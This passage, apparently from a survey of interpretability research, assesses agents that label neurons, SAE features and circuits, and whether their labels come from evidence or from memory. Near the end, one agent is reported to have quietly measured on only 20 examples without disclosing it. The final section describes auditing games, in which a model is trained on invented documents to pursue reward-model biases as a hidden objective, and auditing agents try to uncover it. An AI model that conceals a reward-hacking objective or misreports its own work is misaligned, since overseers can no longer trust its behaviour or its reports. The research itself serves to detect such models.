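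GPT-4, the best of the four models tested, wrote code that reproduced 33 percent of the numeric functions and 23 percent of the string functions. Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that the best agent failed to describe 48 percent of functions adequately. Agents usually captured a function's general behaviour but often missed local exceptions, such as the exclusion of Asian countries from a function that gives a country's capital. GPT-4 could miss an exception even in numeric functions, where it had been told in the prompt that an interval might behave differently.

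### What starting examples add

The agents also searched too narrowly. They tended to begin with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help identify a function for spiders or *The New York Times*.

Schwettmann and colleagues compared three conditions. The explainer either chose all its own inputs, answered from ten fixed examples, or received the ten examples and then ran experiments. Two of the ten examples were related to the function. To score a description, another model read it and picked which of three examples fitted the function, so guessing would be right 33 percent of the time.

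| Explainer | Concepts: own inputs | Concepts: examples | Concepts: both | Facts: own inputs | Facts: examples | Facts: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56% | 89% | 89% | 78% | 74% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 | 39% | 81% | 88% | 37% | 64% | 68% |
| Llama-2-70B | 34% | 61% | 62% | 47% | 44% | 46% |

For concepts, GPT-4 did much better when given ten examples than when it chose its own inputs, and running experiments in addition to seeing the examples didn't help. For facts, experiments raised its score by 18 points. Two related words may be enough to identify a concept, but ten examples of countries and capitals may not include one of the exceptions.

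The examples gave the explainers an unusual advantage because they came from lists written for each function by people who already knew what the function did. For a real neuron, a search through a large dataset can find strongly activating inputs without anyone knowing what the neuron does, but it may miss rare ones.

The benefit of experiments also depended on the model. Llama-2 gained almost nothing from them and often made up a function's output instead of running the function.

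### Experiments on image neurons

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) applies the loop to real neurons in image models. The agent, MAIA, is built on GPT-4V. It usually starts with the 15 images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, that most activate a neuron, and then tests its hypotheses on generated or edited images. For one neuron, MAIA generated one image of a pet in a bow tie and another of a child in one to test whether the neuron's response depended on the wearer.

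MAIA can also prompt a new copy of GPT-4V to describe what several images have in common. The copy has no record of the earlier experiments, so MAIA's current hypothesis can't influence its answer.

The researchers compared MAIA with MILAN, an older system that labels neurons using a fixed set of images, and with eight interpretability experts who used MAIA's tools. GPT-4 turned each label into prompts for new images. The table gives the average activation on images that should activate the neuron if the label is right. The experts labelled only a quarter of the neurons, so their scores are less reliable.

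| Layer | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, third stage | 1.28 | 1.28 | 2.59 |
| ResNet-152, fourth stage | 5.41 | 7.10 | 7.89 |
| CLIP, third stage | 2.24 | 2.27 | 2.41 |
| CLIP, fourth stage | 3.56 | 4.90 | 4.92 |
| DINO, MLP layer 9 | 3.50 | 6.31 | 8.64 |
| DINO, MLP layer 11 | −1.56 | −1.41 | −0.61 |

MAIA's advantage over MILAN is mostly in late layers. In the first three stages of ResNet-152, their scores differ by no more than 0.05. Neurons in early layers often respond to simple patterns, which may leave less for experiments to correct. MAIA and MILAN also use different models, so the experiments may not explain all of the advantage.

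This score can miss labels that are too narrow. For a label such as "intricate masks", the images that should not activate the neuron might show a red bus or a field of flowers. If the neuron responds to all masks but the label is "Venetian masks", the label can still score well because the test includes no other kinds of masks.

The researchers also built 85 artificial neurons with known labels. Some responded to one concept, some to either of two concepts, and some to a concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges saw the true label and picked the closer of two descriptions. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73 percent of the time and to the experts' 53 percent of the time, and they preferred the experts' to MILAN's 83 percent of the time.

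### How MAIA settles on one image

Rott Shaham and colleagues say that MAIA still needs human supervision because it shows confirmation bias and tends to draw conclusions from small samples. In one example, MAIA had seen the ImageNet images that activated a neuron most, and then generated new images. One of these, an underwater scene, activated the neuron more than any of the ImageNet images had. MAIA stopped experimenting and gave the neuron a label specific to that scene.

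This label was too narrow, so more underwater images might only have confirmed it. MAIA needed to generate the same subject on land.

MAIA's instructions may have contributed to the mistake. They require it to test all its hypotheses and continue until it has proved or disproved each one, but they also include the rule "Only update your hypotheses if image activation values are higher than previous experiments." This rule gives MAIA no reason to revise a hypothesis when an image that should activate the neuron doesn't, even though that result is evidence against the hypothesis. Rott Shaham and colleagues don't report a test without the rule.

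For a different task, MAIA's instructions made it much more likely to run tests that could refute its guess. The target, a ResNet-18 model, had learned to recognise four dog breeds from images in which each breed usually appeared against a particular background. MAIA had to identify neurons that responded to one breed on any background, and reject any neuron it was unsure about. When a neuron's top images all had the same background, MAIA would test whether the background was responsible.

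MAIA kept 22 of 50 neurons. A classifier using those neurons was right on 83.7 percent of images that paired breeds and backgrounds differently from the training images, compared with 73.1 percent for the original network and 75.7 percent for a classifier using 22 neurons selected by a standard statistical method. The prompt also listed the breeds and backgrounds in the training images, but not how they were paired. The researchers didn't vary that information or the strict criteria, so we don't know how much each contributed.

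### First guesses that are too broad

Labels for SAE features often have the opposite problem from MAIA's underwater label. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia had labelled as instructions for web development. Texts written from this label did not activate the feature, because it responds to the Dart programming language. Neuronpedia labelled another feature as third-person singular verbs, but that feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. An agent would have found these labels wrong even if it had only tried to confirm them.

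Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, used GPT-5 to run such tests. The agent reads the ten texts that activate a feature most and proposes four hypotheses. For each, it writes a text that should activate the feature if the hypothesis is right, then accepts, refines or rejects the hypothesis. If a result directly contradicts a hypothesis, the agent tries another text, and it rejects the hypothesis only after repeated failures.

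Most of these tests are meant to confirm a hypothesis, but the agent is also told to make at least one prediction about what will not activate the feature. A reviewer, also GPT-5, can request more tests of this kind before the agent writes its final label.

Han and colleagues compared the results with Neuronpedia's method, using GPT-5 and the same starting texts for both. Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences, written from a label, that activate the feature to at least half its highest activation in the starting texts. Predictive accuracy is a simulator score. The averages below cover ten features in each of four layers per target.

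| Target | Generative accuracy, Neuronpedia | Generative accuracy, SAGE | Predictive accuracy, Neuronpedia | Predictive accuracy, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

SAGE improved generative accuracy much more than predictive accuracy. This is expected, because the agent repeatedly writes texts and checks whether they activate the feature, which is also how the generative test works. The test also favours narrow labels. If a feature responds to every month but its label is "the word January", all the new sentences will contain "January" and the label will score 1.0. The simulator score is more likely to reveal the mistake, because its test texts can include other months.

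Still, many of the changes were real corrections. Neuronpedia described one Qwen3-4B feature as detecting negative contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the label to the ending of "can't". A Gemma feature had a label about synchronising threads in software, and SAGE confirmed that it activated on locks in several programming languages but not on "He turned the lock on the door."

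Repeated revision can also produce a label that is little more than a list of test results. One label describes a feature as responding to "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but not to "Amsterdam" or "hamster". The label may be correct, but it would be more convincing if it also predicted the result for a word the agent had not tried.

Not every agent improves on one-shot labels, as Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison with Delphi showed.

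### Choosing inputs that could refute a label

Testing an input outside the label is useful only if the input could plausibly activate the unit. The label "anything about locks" would pass a test on random sentences about football, even if the feature responds only to locks in code. A sentence about a locked door would be a better test, because the label predicts that the feature will respond to it.

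Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, used similarity to select this kind of close negative sentence. They report that these sentences refuted labels more effectively and exposed biases in existing methods toward labels that were too broad and ignored multiple meanings. They credit improvements in the labels to dividing them into structured components and refining them through a tree of revisions. The close negatives served mainly to make the evaluation harder, so these results are not evidence that an agent writes better labels when it chooses such inputs itself.

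Tests designed to refute a label can also overturn a whole category of labels. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) examined features that seemed to detect reasoning because they activated more on reasoning texts than on other texts. Reasoning texts also tend to share stock phrases, and an SAE may keep a feature for one of these phrases while losing the more varied signs of reasoning. A version of the same work, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, describes variants of strongly activating reasoning texts that suppressed the feature. An agent that tested only typical reasoning texts would have kept confirming the label, because those texts would usually contain the stock phrases too.

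Researchers can also require an explainer to try to refute its own conclusion. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an agent that looks for visual details an image model relies on. It might conclude, for example, that a model favours suits in corporate settings. Unlike MAIA, which could have stopped after its underwater image, this agent must then score its conclusion on new images with and without the detail. If the conclusion doesn't hold up, the agent starts a new round of tests.

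In AIM (Automated Interpretability Modelling), a project by Razgar based on MAIA, the agent forms a hypothesis and then generates or edits images to increase the activations. This can find a stronger example, but it gives the agent little reason to look for inputs that would contradict the hypothesis. Razgar acknowledges that AIM needs human supervision because of confirmation bias.

Razgar reports that judges preferred AIM's labels to MAIA's 68 percent of the time, and that AIM scored 85.2 percent on the dog-breed task, compared with MAIA's 83.7. AIM also differs from MAIA in its language model, its use of an SAE and its use of a game engine to make test images, so these gains don't show that searching for higher activations improves labels. The figures are also hard to trust, because the other results in the dog-breed comparison are identical to those in the MAIA study, even though Razgar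 names ResNet-152 as the target and the MAIA study used ResNet-18.

### More evidence, or a free choice of evidence?

An agent that runs experiments sees more inputs than a one-shot explainer and chooses which ones. Either difference could improve its labels. Han and colleagues gave SAGE and the baseline the same model and starting texts, but only SAGE received further activations, so their results don't separate the two effects. SAGE also had several hypotheses, and starting with ten instead of five raised its predictive accuracy from 0.648 to 0.664.

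FIND comes closer, because in one condition explainers chose their own inputs and received no examples. GPT-4's low score on concepts in that condition shows that choosing inputs alone can help less than having a few good examples. But GPT-4's 18-point gain on facts came from experiments that gave it both more inputs and a choice of inputs, so choice alone may not explain the gain.

MAIA's developers ran a similar comparison by removing tools from the agent. With only ImageNet images, MAIA's labels scored 3.53 for ResNet-152, 1.48 for DINO and 2.34 for CLIP, measured by average activation on images that should activate the neuron. With only images it generated using Stable Diffusion, the scores were 3.56, 1.98 and 3.62. The full system did better on average than either version. The same model wrote the labels each time, so this comparison is fairer than the one with MILAN. However, an agent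 that can generate images can also keep adding to its evidence.

To test whether choosing inputs helps, researchers could let an agent select 20 inputs for each feature and give a one-shot explainer 20 others, picked at random from texts similar to the starting examples. If the agent's labels were no better, the additional evidence would explain the gain. A third explainer could receive the agent's 20 inputs and activations all at once. If it did as well as the agent, the benefit would come from having well-chosen inputs rather than from forming and revising hypotheses along the way.

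The quality of the inputs matters too. With a better image generator, DALL-E 3, MAIA's labels scored 4.64 for ResNet-152 and 4.34 for CLIP, though only 1.88 for DINO. MAIA's image tools also sometimes failed to follow its instructions. For example, if MAIA is testing a neuron that responds to bow ties and asks the editing tool to replace a bow tie with a plain shirt, but the bow tie stays in the picture, the neuron's activation will stay high. MAIA may then wrongly conclude that the neuron doesn't respond to bow ties.

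## Do circuit-labelling agents work from evidence or from memory?

A circuit-labelling agent receives a list of the components that carry out a task and must explain what each one does. If researchers have already published an explanation of the circuit, a correct label may come from the agent's experiments, its memory of a paper, or a sensible guess about how any model would do the task.

### The indirect object circuit

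The best-known case is the indirect object task, in which the target has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how GPT-2 small does this. The model has 12 attention layers, each with 12 heads that can bring in information from different tokens. According to the paper, the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. The paper attributed this to 26 heads in seven classes.

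| Class | Heads | Published role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that copy to signal that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name mover heads' attention away from "John", the subject |
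| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name if the name mover heads stop working |

The evidence is stronger for some roles than for others. To test the name movers, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended to a single name. That name was among the top five tokens in over 95 percent of cases, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. For the duplicate token and induction heads, they left out some checks because they lacked time. They found the backup heads when they switched off all three name movers to look for similar heads they had missed. To their surprise, the circuit's preference for the right name fell by only 5 percent.

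### An agent that studies one head at a time

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested whether an agent could reproduce explanations like this. The agent was built on Claude Opus 4.1. It received 20 example sentences and studied each component separately with four tools:

- Attention patterns show which tokens a head attends to.
- The logit lens multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix to list the tokens it favours.
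- Activation patching replaces the component's output with its output on another sentence.
- A position tool numbers the tokens, so that the agent can examine the right one.

The agent started with attention and logit-lens results for ten sentences. In each round it interpreted the latest results, wrote several hypotheses and chose new experiments, often on sentences it had made up. It stopped when it judged a label good enough. Claude then grouped the labelled components by function, without running further experiments.

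In one run, the agent examined head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), a name mover. It saw that the head attended strongly to the person who was not giving anything. It tried sentences with other verbs, with three people, and with companies instead of people. It finally labelled the head as identifying human recipients by attending to the person who isn't acting. This is close to the published role, but the agent credited the head with choosing the recipient, which Wang and colleagues attribute largely to the S-inhibition heads. An agent that studies heads separately can easily make this mistake, because it sees the result of the choice in head 9.9 but not the heads that caused it.

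Haklay and colleagues used six published circuits. GPT-5, acting as judge, matched each label to the closest published description. The last column below gives the score, calculated from the published groups, that a labeller would get by assigning every component the most common role.

| Task | Target | Components | Published groups | Score for always giving the most common role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
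| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 18 | 6 | 22% |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 | 29% |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 small | 12 | 2 | 67% |
| Completing an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 | 3 | 50% |
| Recalling an object's colour | GPT-2 medium | 27 | 3 | 41% |
| Recalling what is in a box | Llama-7B | 64 | 4 | 63% |

A one-shot explainer, also Claude Opus 4.1, received fixed results from the same tools, including patching with ten randomly chosen sentences. It did about as well as the agent, although the agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component analysis. Neither consistently matched the published explanations.

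The scoring may understate the agent's advantage. If the initial results are enough to pick the right role from a short list, further experiments can't raise the score, even when they make the label more precise. For example, the agent found that head 9.9 did not respond to companies in the same way, but the judge could not reward this finding.

### Claude could recite the circuit

Haklay and colleagues also tested Claude's recall of the indirect object circuit, without tools or web access. The answer they print gives the published role of 16 of the 18 heads, but wrongly puts two heads in the duplicate token class. GPT-5, the judge, recalled less of the circuit. It named two of the three name movers, but only one of the two S-inhibition heads it listed was right.

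Claude did not say during the analysis that it recognised the task. Most of its labels did not use the published terms, though the one-shot explainer did call head 9.9 a "name mover". Neither system reproduced the findings perfectly, despite knowing the answers.

Claude may not have connected the example sentences with the paper. The recall question, which included the circuit's name and a request for its heads, was a much stronger cue than a sentence about Mary and John. Or Claude may have made the connection and still put the experimental results first, as its instructions required. The transcripts alone gave little reason to suspect that it could recall anything about the circuit.

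An explainer can also guess a circuit it hasn't memorised. In the box task, the target reads a list such as "The apple is in box C, the cat is in box D" and must complete "Box C contains the". Claude said in every run that it didn't recognise this circuit. It still guessed that some heads link objects to boxes, others find the box being asked about, and late heads retrieve the object, which is broadly what the published analysis found. It suggested layers 8 to 11 for the retrieval, but the published heads are in layers 14 to 29. The judge would not have detected this error, because it compared only descriptions of function.

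*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) reports problems in agents' replications of published interpretability research. One agent used only the first 20 examples to measure how well an acronym circuit matched its target, and did not mention this in its report. Other reports did not adequately justify their conclusions. The paper suggests that the agents may have remembered existing work, but carelessness could produce the same reports.

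### Mixing noise into the evidence

To find out whether Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues gradually corrupted the results of its experiments on the indirect object circuit. For each tool, they shuffled the numbers in the real result and mixed the two versions:

evidence = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result.

The evidence is intact at α = 0 and entirely replaced by its shuffled version at α = 1. The accuracy of both the agent and the one-shot explainer hardly changed up to about α = 0.7, then fell sharply.

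This rules out pure recall, because an explainer that ignored its evidence and answered from memory of the paper would have been just as accurate at α = 1.

The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret. Claude might have used its memory to make up for the damaged evidence, or that evidence might still have been good enough on its own. In an invented example, a head gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.80 and four other tokens 0.05 each, and the shuffle moves the 0.80 to "store".

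| Share of noise (α) | "Mary" | "store" | Each other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.275 | 0.575 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.125 | 0.725 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

At α = 0.7, "store" looks more important than "Mary" in this sentence. In the next sentence, the shuffle will probably make a different word look important, but the recipient's name will again look more important than it would by chance. An explainer could still see the pattern by comparing ten sentences, without relying on memory.

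The sharp fall in accuracy doesn't rule out partial reliance on memory either. Claude might need to see a head attend to the recipient before it remembers that such heads are called name movers. Noise would then lower accuracy by removing that cue, even though the label had come from the paper. Claude might also have trusted clear but false results over a correct memory. In that case, its accuracy at α = 1 would measure how far it defers to evidence, and it could still be relying on memory when the evidence is ambiguous.

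To distinguish evidence from memory, researchers could repeat the test on a circuit that Claude can't have read about and see whether the agent is just as accurate. They could also run the experiments on an S-inhibition head but tell the agent that it was examining head 9.9. The agent would describe the inhibition if it worked from the evidence, but might report a name mover if it remembered the paper.

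### Published labels that look doubtful

Comparing an agent's labels with published ones also assumes that the published labels are right. An earlier study had labelled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of them. The label described the head's role in the indirect object task, so this result doesn't refute it, but it does make the label a poor general description of the head.

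A test on 500 examples also casts doubt on the published explanation of the box circuit, which assigns 40 heads to fetching the correct object. Only 12 of those heads attended most to that object in more than half of the examples. One head did so in 2 percent of them. For another, the logit lens ranked an incorrect object from the prompt highest in 66 percent of examples.

An explainer would get full marks for all these heads by reciting the published roles, but it might lose marks for describing the exceptions accurately. Where a published label is wrong, the comparison therefore favours memory over evidence.

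### Swapping heads to score a grouping

Haklay and colleagues therefore developed a score that needs no human labels. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the target's output. They made two exchanges for each pair. One swapped the query and key weights (KQ), which determine where a head attends, and the other swapped the value and output weights (OV), which determine what it writes. The distance between two heads is

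dist(h₁, h₂) = ½(√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV),

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the probabilities of the next token changed. It is zero if the swap changed nothing. The researchers averaged the distances over 40 examples.

They then calculated a silhouette score for each grouping. For a single head this is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.4, the head scores 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. If its group were the more distant one, with a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, it would score −0.75.

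| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | One-shot explainer, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems' groupings beat random ones on every circuit but usually fell well short of the published ones. Results varied a lot between runs. The best acronym groupings scored 0.30, above the published one. In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher swap scores also tended to agree more with the published groups, but for Pythia-160M there was almost no relation.

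The swap test needs no expert answer key, and it can show that a published grouping is poor. It can't show where a grouping came from, since a correct grouping recited from memory would score as well as one the agent worked out. It also doesn't score the names, so an agent could put all the name movers together and call them induction heads without lowering its score.

### Circuits that no paper describes

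Another way to deal with memory is to test agents on circuits whose explanations they can't have read. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting. The programs show what each of the 163 components does. The study left out two models for the indirect object task because an agent might remember that circuit.

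Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it, and tests that hypothesis by intervening on the component. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries again, up to three times. The researchers also ran HyVE without the observations or without the tests. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for its descriptions of the components and for its account of the whole task.

| Model behind the agent | Components: full / no observations / no tests | Whole task: full / no observations / no tests |
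|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 / 0.47 / 0.45 | 0.63 / 0.59 / 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.75 / 0.57 / 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 / 0.52 / 0.53 | 0.83 / 0.73 / 0.69 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.25 / 0.21 / 0.24 | 0.25 / 0.23 / 0.24 |

Claude and Gemini clearly benefited from both kinds of evidence. GPT-5.4 hardly benefited on the component descriptions, perhaps because 48 percent of its attempts to run code failed. It designed the soundest tests of the four but often couldn't carry them out.

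The agent kept much of its score without one of the stages, and guessing probably helped. It always saw five examples of the task's inputs and outputs. When it described the whole task, it was instructed to trust these examples if they conflicted with what it had found inside the model. An agent could therefore describe the task correctly while misunderstanding the circuit.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to the general coding agent Claude Code, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It named as many tasks correctly as HyVE did with the same model, but it intervened on a component in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation, and in 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the target.

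A test on Llama-3-8B is better evidence that agents can label a natural circuit without remembering it. The circuit adds three numbers, and the paper that described it appeared after the reported training cutoffs of the models involved. Human raters judged HyVE's labels for ten components. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight were correct and two partly correct. With GPT-5.4, six were correct and three partly correct. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions for the small transformers, only one was correct and two partly correct. Gemini often treated a signal that correlated with the answer as a cause of it.

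### Naming groups of features in attribution graphs

Besides recalling published circuits, an agent can use ordinary knowledge of the world to supply a label, as attribution graphs illustrate.

An attribution graph shows which features contributed to one particular output and how they influenced one another. Even a short prompt can involve hundreds or thousands of features, so researchers group related ones into named supernodes. This grouping can take an hour or two per graph. Arora and colleagues automated it by grouping neurons with similar measured effects. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had the language model GPT-5 mini group features by reading descriptions of them.

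1. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five activating texts and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses.
2. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, forms groups and names them.
3. It adds the remaining features to these groups, or leaves them out.
4. It reviews the result, merging some groups and dropping others.

Patel and colleagues tried this on 100 prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The target model, Gemma-2-2B, is thought to work out the state before answering "Austin". GPT-5 mini produced a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. Of the other three graphs, two contained a suitable feature that GPT-5 mini had missed, and one contained none.

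But GPT-5 mini also received the prompt at every step, and the target's three most likely answers when it grouped the features. Anyone who reads "Dallas" and "Austin" and knows some geography will expect a group called "Texas". The instructions discourage relying on that expectation by requiring group names to come from the descriptions, but they also encourage it by telling the model to keep groups that represent intermediate steps in the reasoning.

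### Do the controls exclude geography?

GPT-5 mini did not add the expected state to every graph. It had to build groups from existing features, and it made no state group for the graph that had no suitable feature. When tested on neurons instead of transcoder features, it found no Vermont group for a prompt about Burlington, although it had found one among the features. A labeller relying on geography alone would have added Vermont both times. This evidence comes from only two cases, however.

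A subtler error would be to give a real feature too specific a name. If a feature responds to any Southern state, GPT-5 mini might call it "Texas" because the prompt mentions Dallas.

Patel and colleagues checked that the groups affect the target. Switching off the intermediate group lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling its activity raised it. But this would also happen if the group's features supported "Austin" for some reason other than representing Texas. They report no comparison with other groups of equal size and influence. Their steering test therefore shows that the features affect the answer, but not that they mean "Texas".

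Comparing the automatic groups with human ones doesn't settle the question either. On 15 graphs that people had annotated, a judge read a group's description and picked which of ten candidate features belonged to the group. It was right 83 percent of the time for the groups GPT-5 mini made from the top 100 features, and 67 percent for the human groups. This test favours the automatic groups, because the judge chose among written descriptions and GPT-5 mini had also formed its groups from written descriptions. When the judge had to pick out activating texts instead, the automatic and human groups scored almost the same.

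The arithmetic results suggest that GPT-5 mini doesn't always name the mechanism that earlier research would predict. That research had found that language models add numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. But in about 200 graphs for additions, only 12 of 1,885 groups had names that referred to any arithmetic mechanism, and most just named digits or symbols. The groups still scored well on the same interpretability tests, so those tests can't show whether a set of groups explains how the target works.

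Hiding the prompt and the predicted answers from GPT-5 mini would be a more direct control. If it still labelled the group "Texas" from the feature descriptions, the label could not have come from its knowledge of geography. Researchers could also show it a false prompt about Miami and see whether it labelled the group "Florida".

### Names from measured activations

Probe prompting, first released in November 2025, uses fixed rules instead of a language model to name features. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) have a language model pick out the concepts in a prompt and write four or five short test sentences about them, called probes. A program measures each feature's activation on every probe. The rules then give the feature a role and a name, usually the content word on which it activates most.

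For the Dallas prompt, one feature peaked on the word "is". In the probes it also peaked on "the" and "as", each time just before a mention of a capital, which suggests that it wasn't simply detecting "is". Under the rules, it therefore received the label "Say (capital)", which means that it prepares the target to output that word.

Birardi and Paulo tested the names by swapping one entity for another. For example, they suppressed the groups for Indiana, amplified those for Minnesota, and checked whether the target named Minnesota's capital instead of Indiana's. They compared this with changing random features, matched for number and layer, and with changing the most influential features in the graph, matched for total influence. The table shows how often the target gave the intended answer.

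| Question | Pairs | Named groups | Random features | Influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's US state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The capitals test by Patel and colleagues lacked these controls. A group with the wrong name would rarely move the answer to the right capital, however influential its features were. In a smaller test with Dallas as the destination, the automatic groups worked for 40 of 49 states and groups annotated by people worked for 38, though the people needed only 21 features.

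Birardi and Paulo measured success generously, counting the best of several combinations of groups and searching for a strength that worked, though they ran a similar search for the controls. More importantly, many combinations included the groups for the answer itself. Amplifying "Saint Paul" could produce "Saint Paul" even if the "Minnesota" group had the wrong name, so the overall rate alone doesn't confirm the intermediate step.

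Knowledge of geography can also still influence the labels through the probes. The language model that wrote the probes for Dallas mentioned Texas several times and no other state. A feature that responded equally to every Southern state would probably peak on "Texas", and the rules would then label it "Texas". Birardi and Paulo propose adding near-miss probes, which differ from the original sentence in one concept that the target might confuse. A probe about Georgia would show whether a feature labelled "Texas" also responds to another state.

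## Does it help an investigating agent to know what the target was trained on?

An investigating agent has to find out what a whole model does that it shouldn't, and why, which is a broader job than labeling features and circuits. The cause may be in the training data, so being able to search that data should help. But the data is enormous, and the agent's assumptions can easily lead it to search the wrong part.

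Researchers test such agents with auditing games. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and an investigator who doesn't know what the behaviour is tries to find it. Because the first group knows the behaviour, it can measure how often investigators find it with different kinds of access.

### A motive planted in the training data

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues proposed auditing games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their target pursues high scores from a reward model, which grades another model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used a target based on Claude Haiku 3.5 and describe its training in two stages.

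1. The target read a corpus that included documents about an invented research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The paper lists 52 preferences that all reward models are said to share, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these preferences.

An investigator who notices that the target puts chocolate in every recipe has found only a symptom. To win, the investigator must find what connects the target's odd habits, which is that the target has learned they exploit errors in reward models.

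*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams in the original game found the objective. Access to the training data seems to have been decisive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success at this task in earlier work relied crucially on that access. Anthropic explains that interpretability tools helped auditors win by making it easier to trace the odd behaviour back to the data.

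Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helps. Human auditors also differ in skill, and they cannot usefully repeat an audit after learning the answer. Agents avoid both problems because researchers can start many of them from the same point.

Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (July 2025) describes an agent that could chat with the target, search its training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools. In one run, the agent's tools led it to suspect that a target recommended bottled water too often, and it confirmed this by chatting with the target.

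In the game with the hidden motive, a single agent won 13 percent of the time. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the win rate to 42 percent.

That is less than one might expect from many attempts. If each agent succeeds 13 percent of the time and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n agents succeeds is 1 − 0.87ⁿ, or 43 percent for four agents. Either the agents tended to fail in the same cases, or the combining step sometimes discarded a correct answer. Copies of one model probably favour the same early hypotheses, and running more of them does little to correct a shared assumption.

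Anthropic says interpretability tools and training-data search were the keys to winning, but the two overlap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the 2025 agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the target's own data and failed with one whose training text lacked the Oxford documents. An SAE learns features for ideas that appear often in its training text, so the first SAE may have been little more than an indirect way to search the data. An agent using such an SAE could benefit from knowledge of the training data without opening any of the documents.

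Anthropic also developed its agents on the same game it used to test them, so the rates may not carry over to other targets.

### Reading the motive without the data

A real model's misbehaviour may come from very rare training texts, or from no particular texts at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether an agent could succeed without the target's training data by using a natural language autoencoder, which describes the target's activations in words. They trained the natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on general text that did not include the Oxford documents.

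The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent because it didn't know the paper that introduced the game. This rules out the possibility that the agent had already read the answer, which is hard to exclude in the circuit experiments.

| Agent | Access | Found the motive |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, 2025 | Chat, training-data search, interpretability tools | 13% |
| Many agents combined, 2025 | The same | 42% |
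| One agent, 2026 | No training data, no autoencoder | Under 3% |
| One agent, 2026 | No training data, with autoencoder | 12–15% |

The 2025 and 2026 rates aren't comparable, because the agents used different models and software. In the 2026 test, the autoencoder raised the success rate at least fourfold, but the agent still missed the motive in about six audits out of seven.

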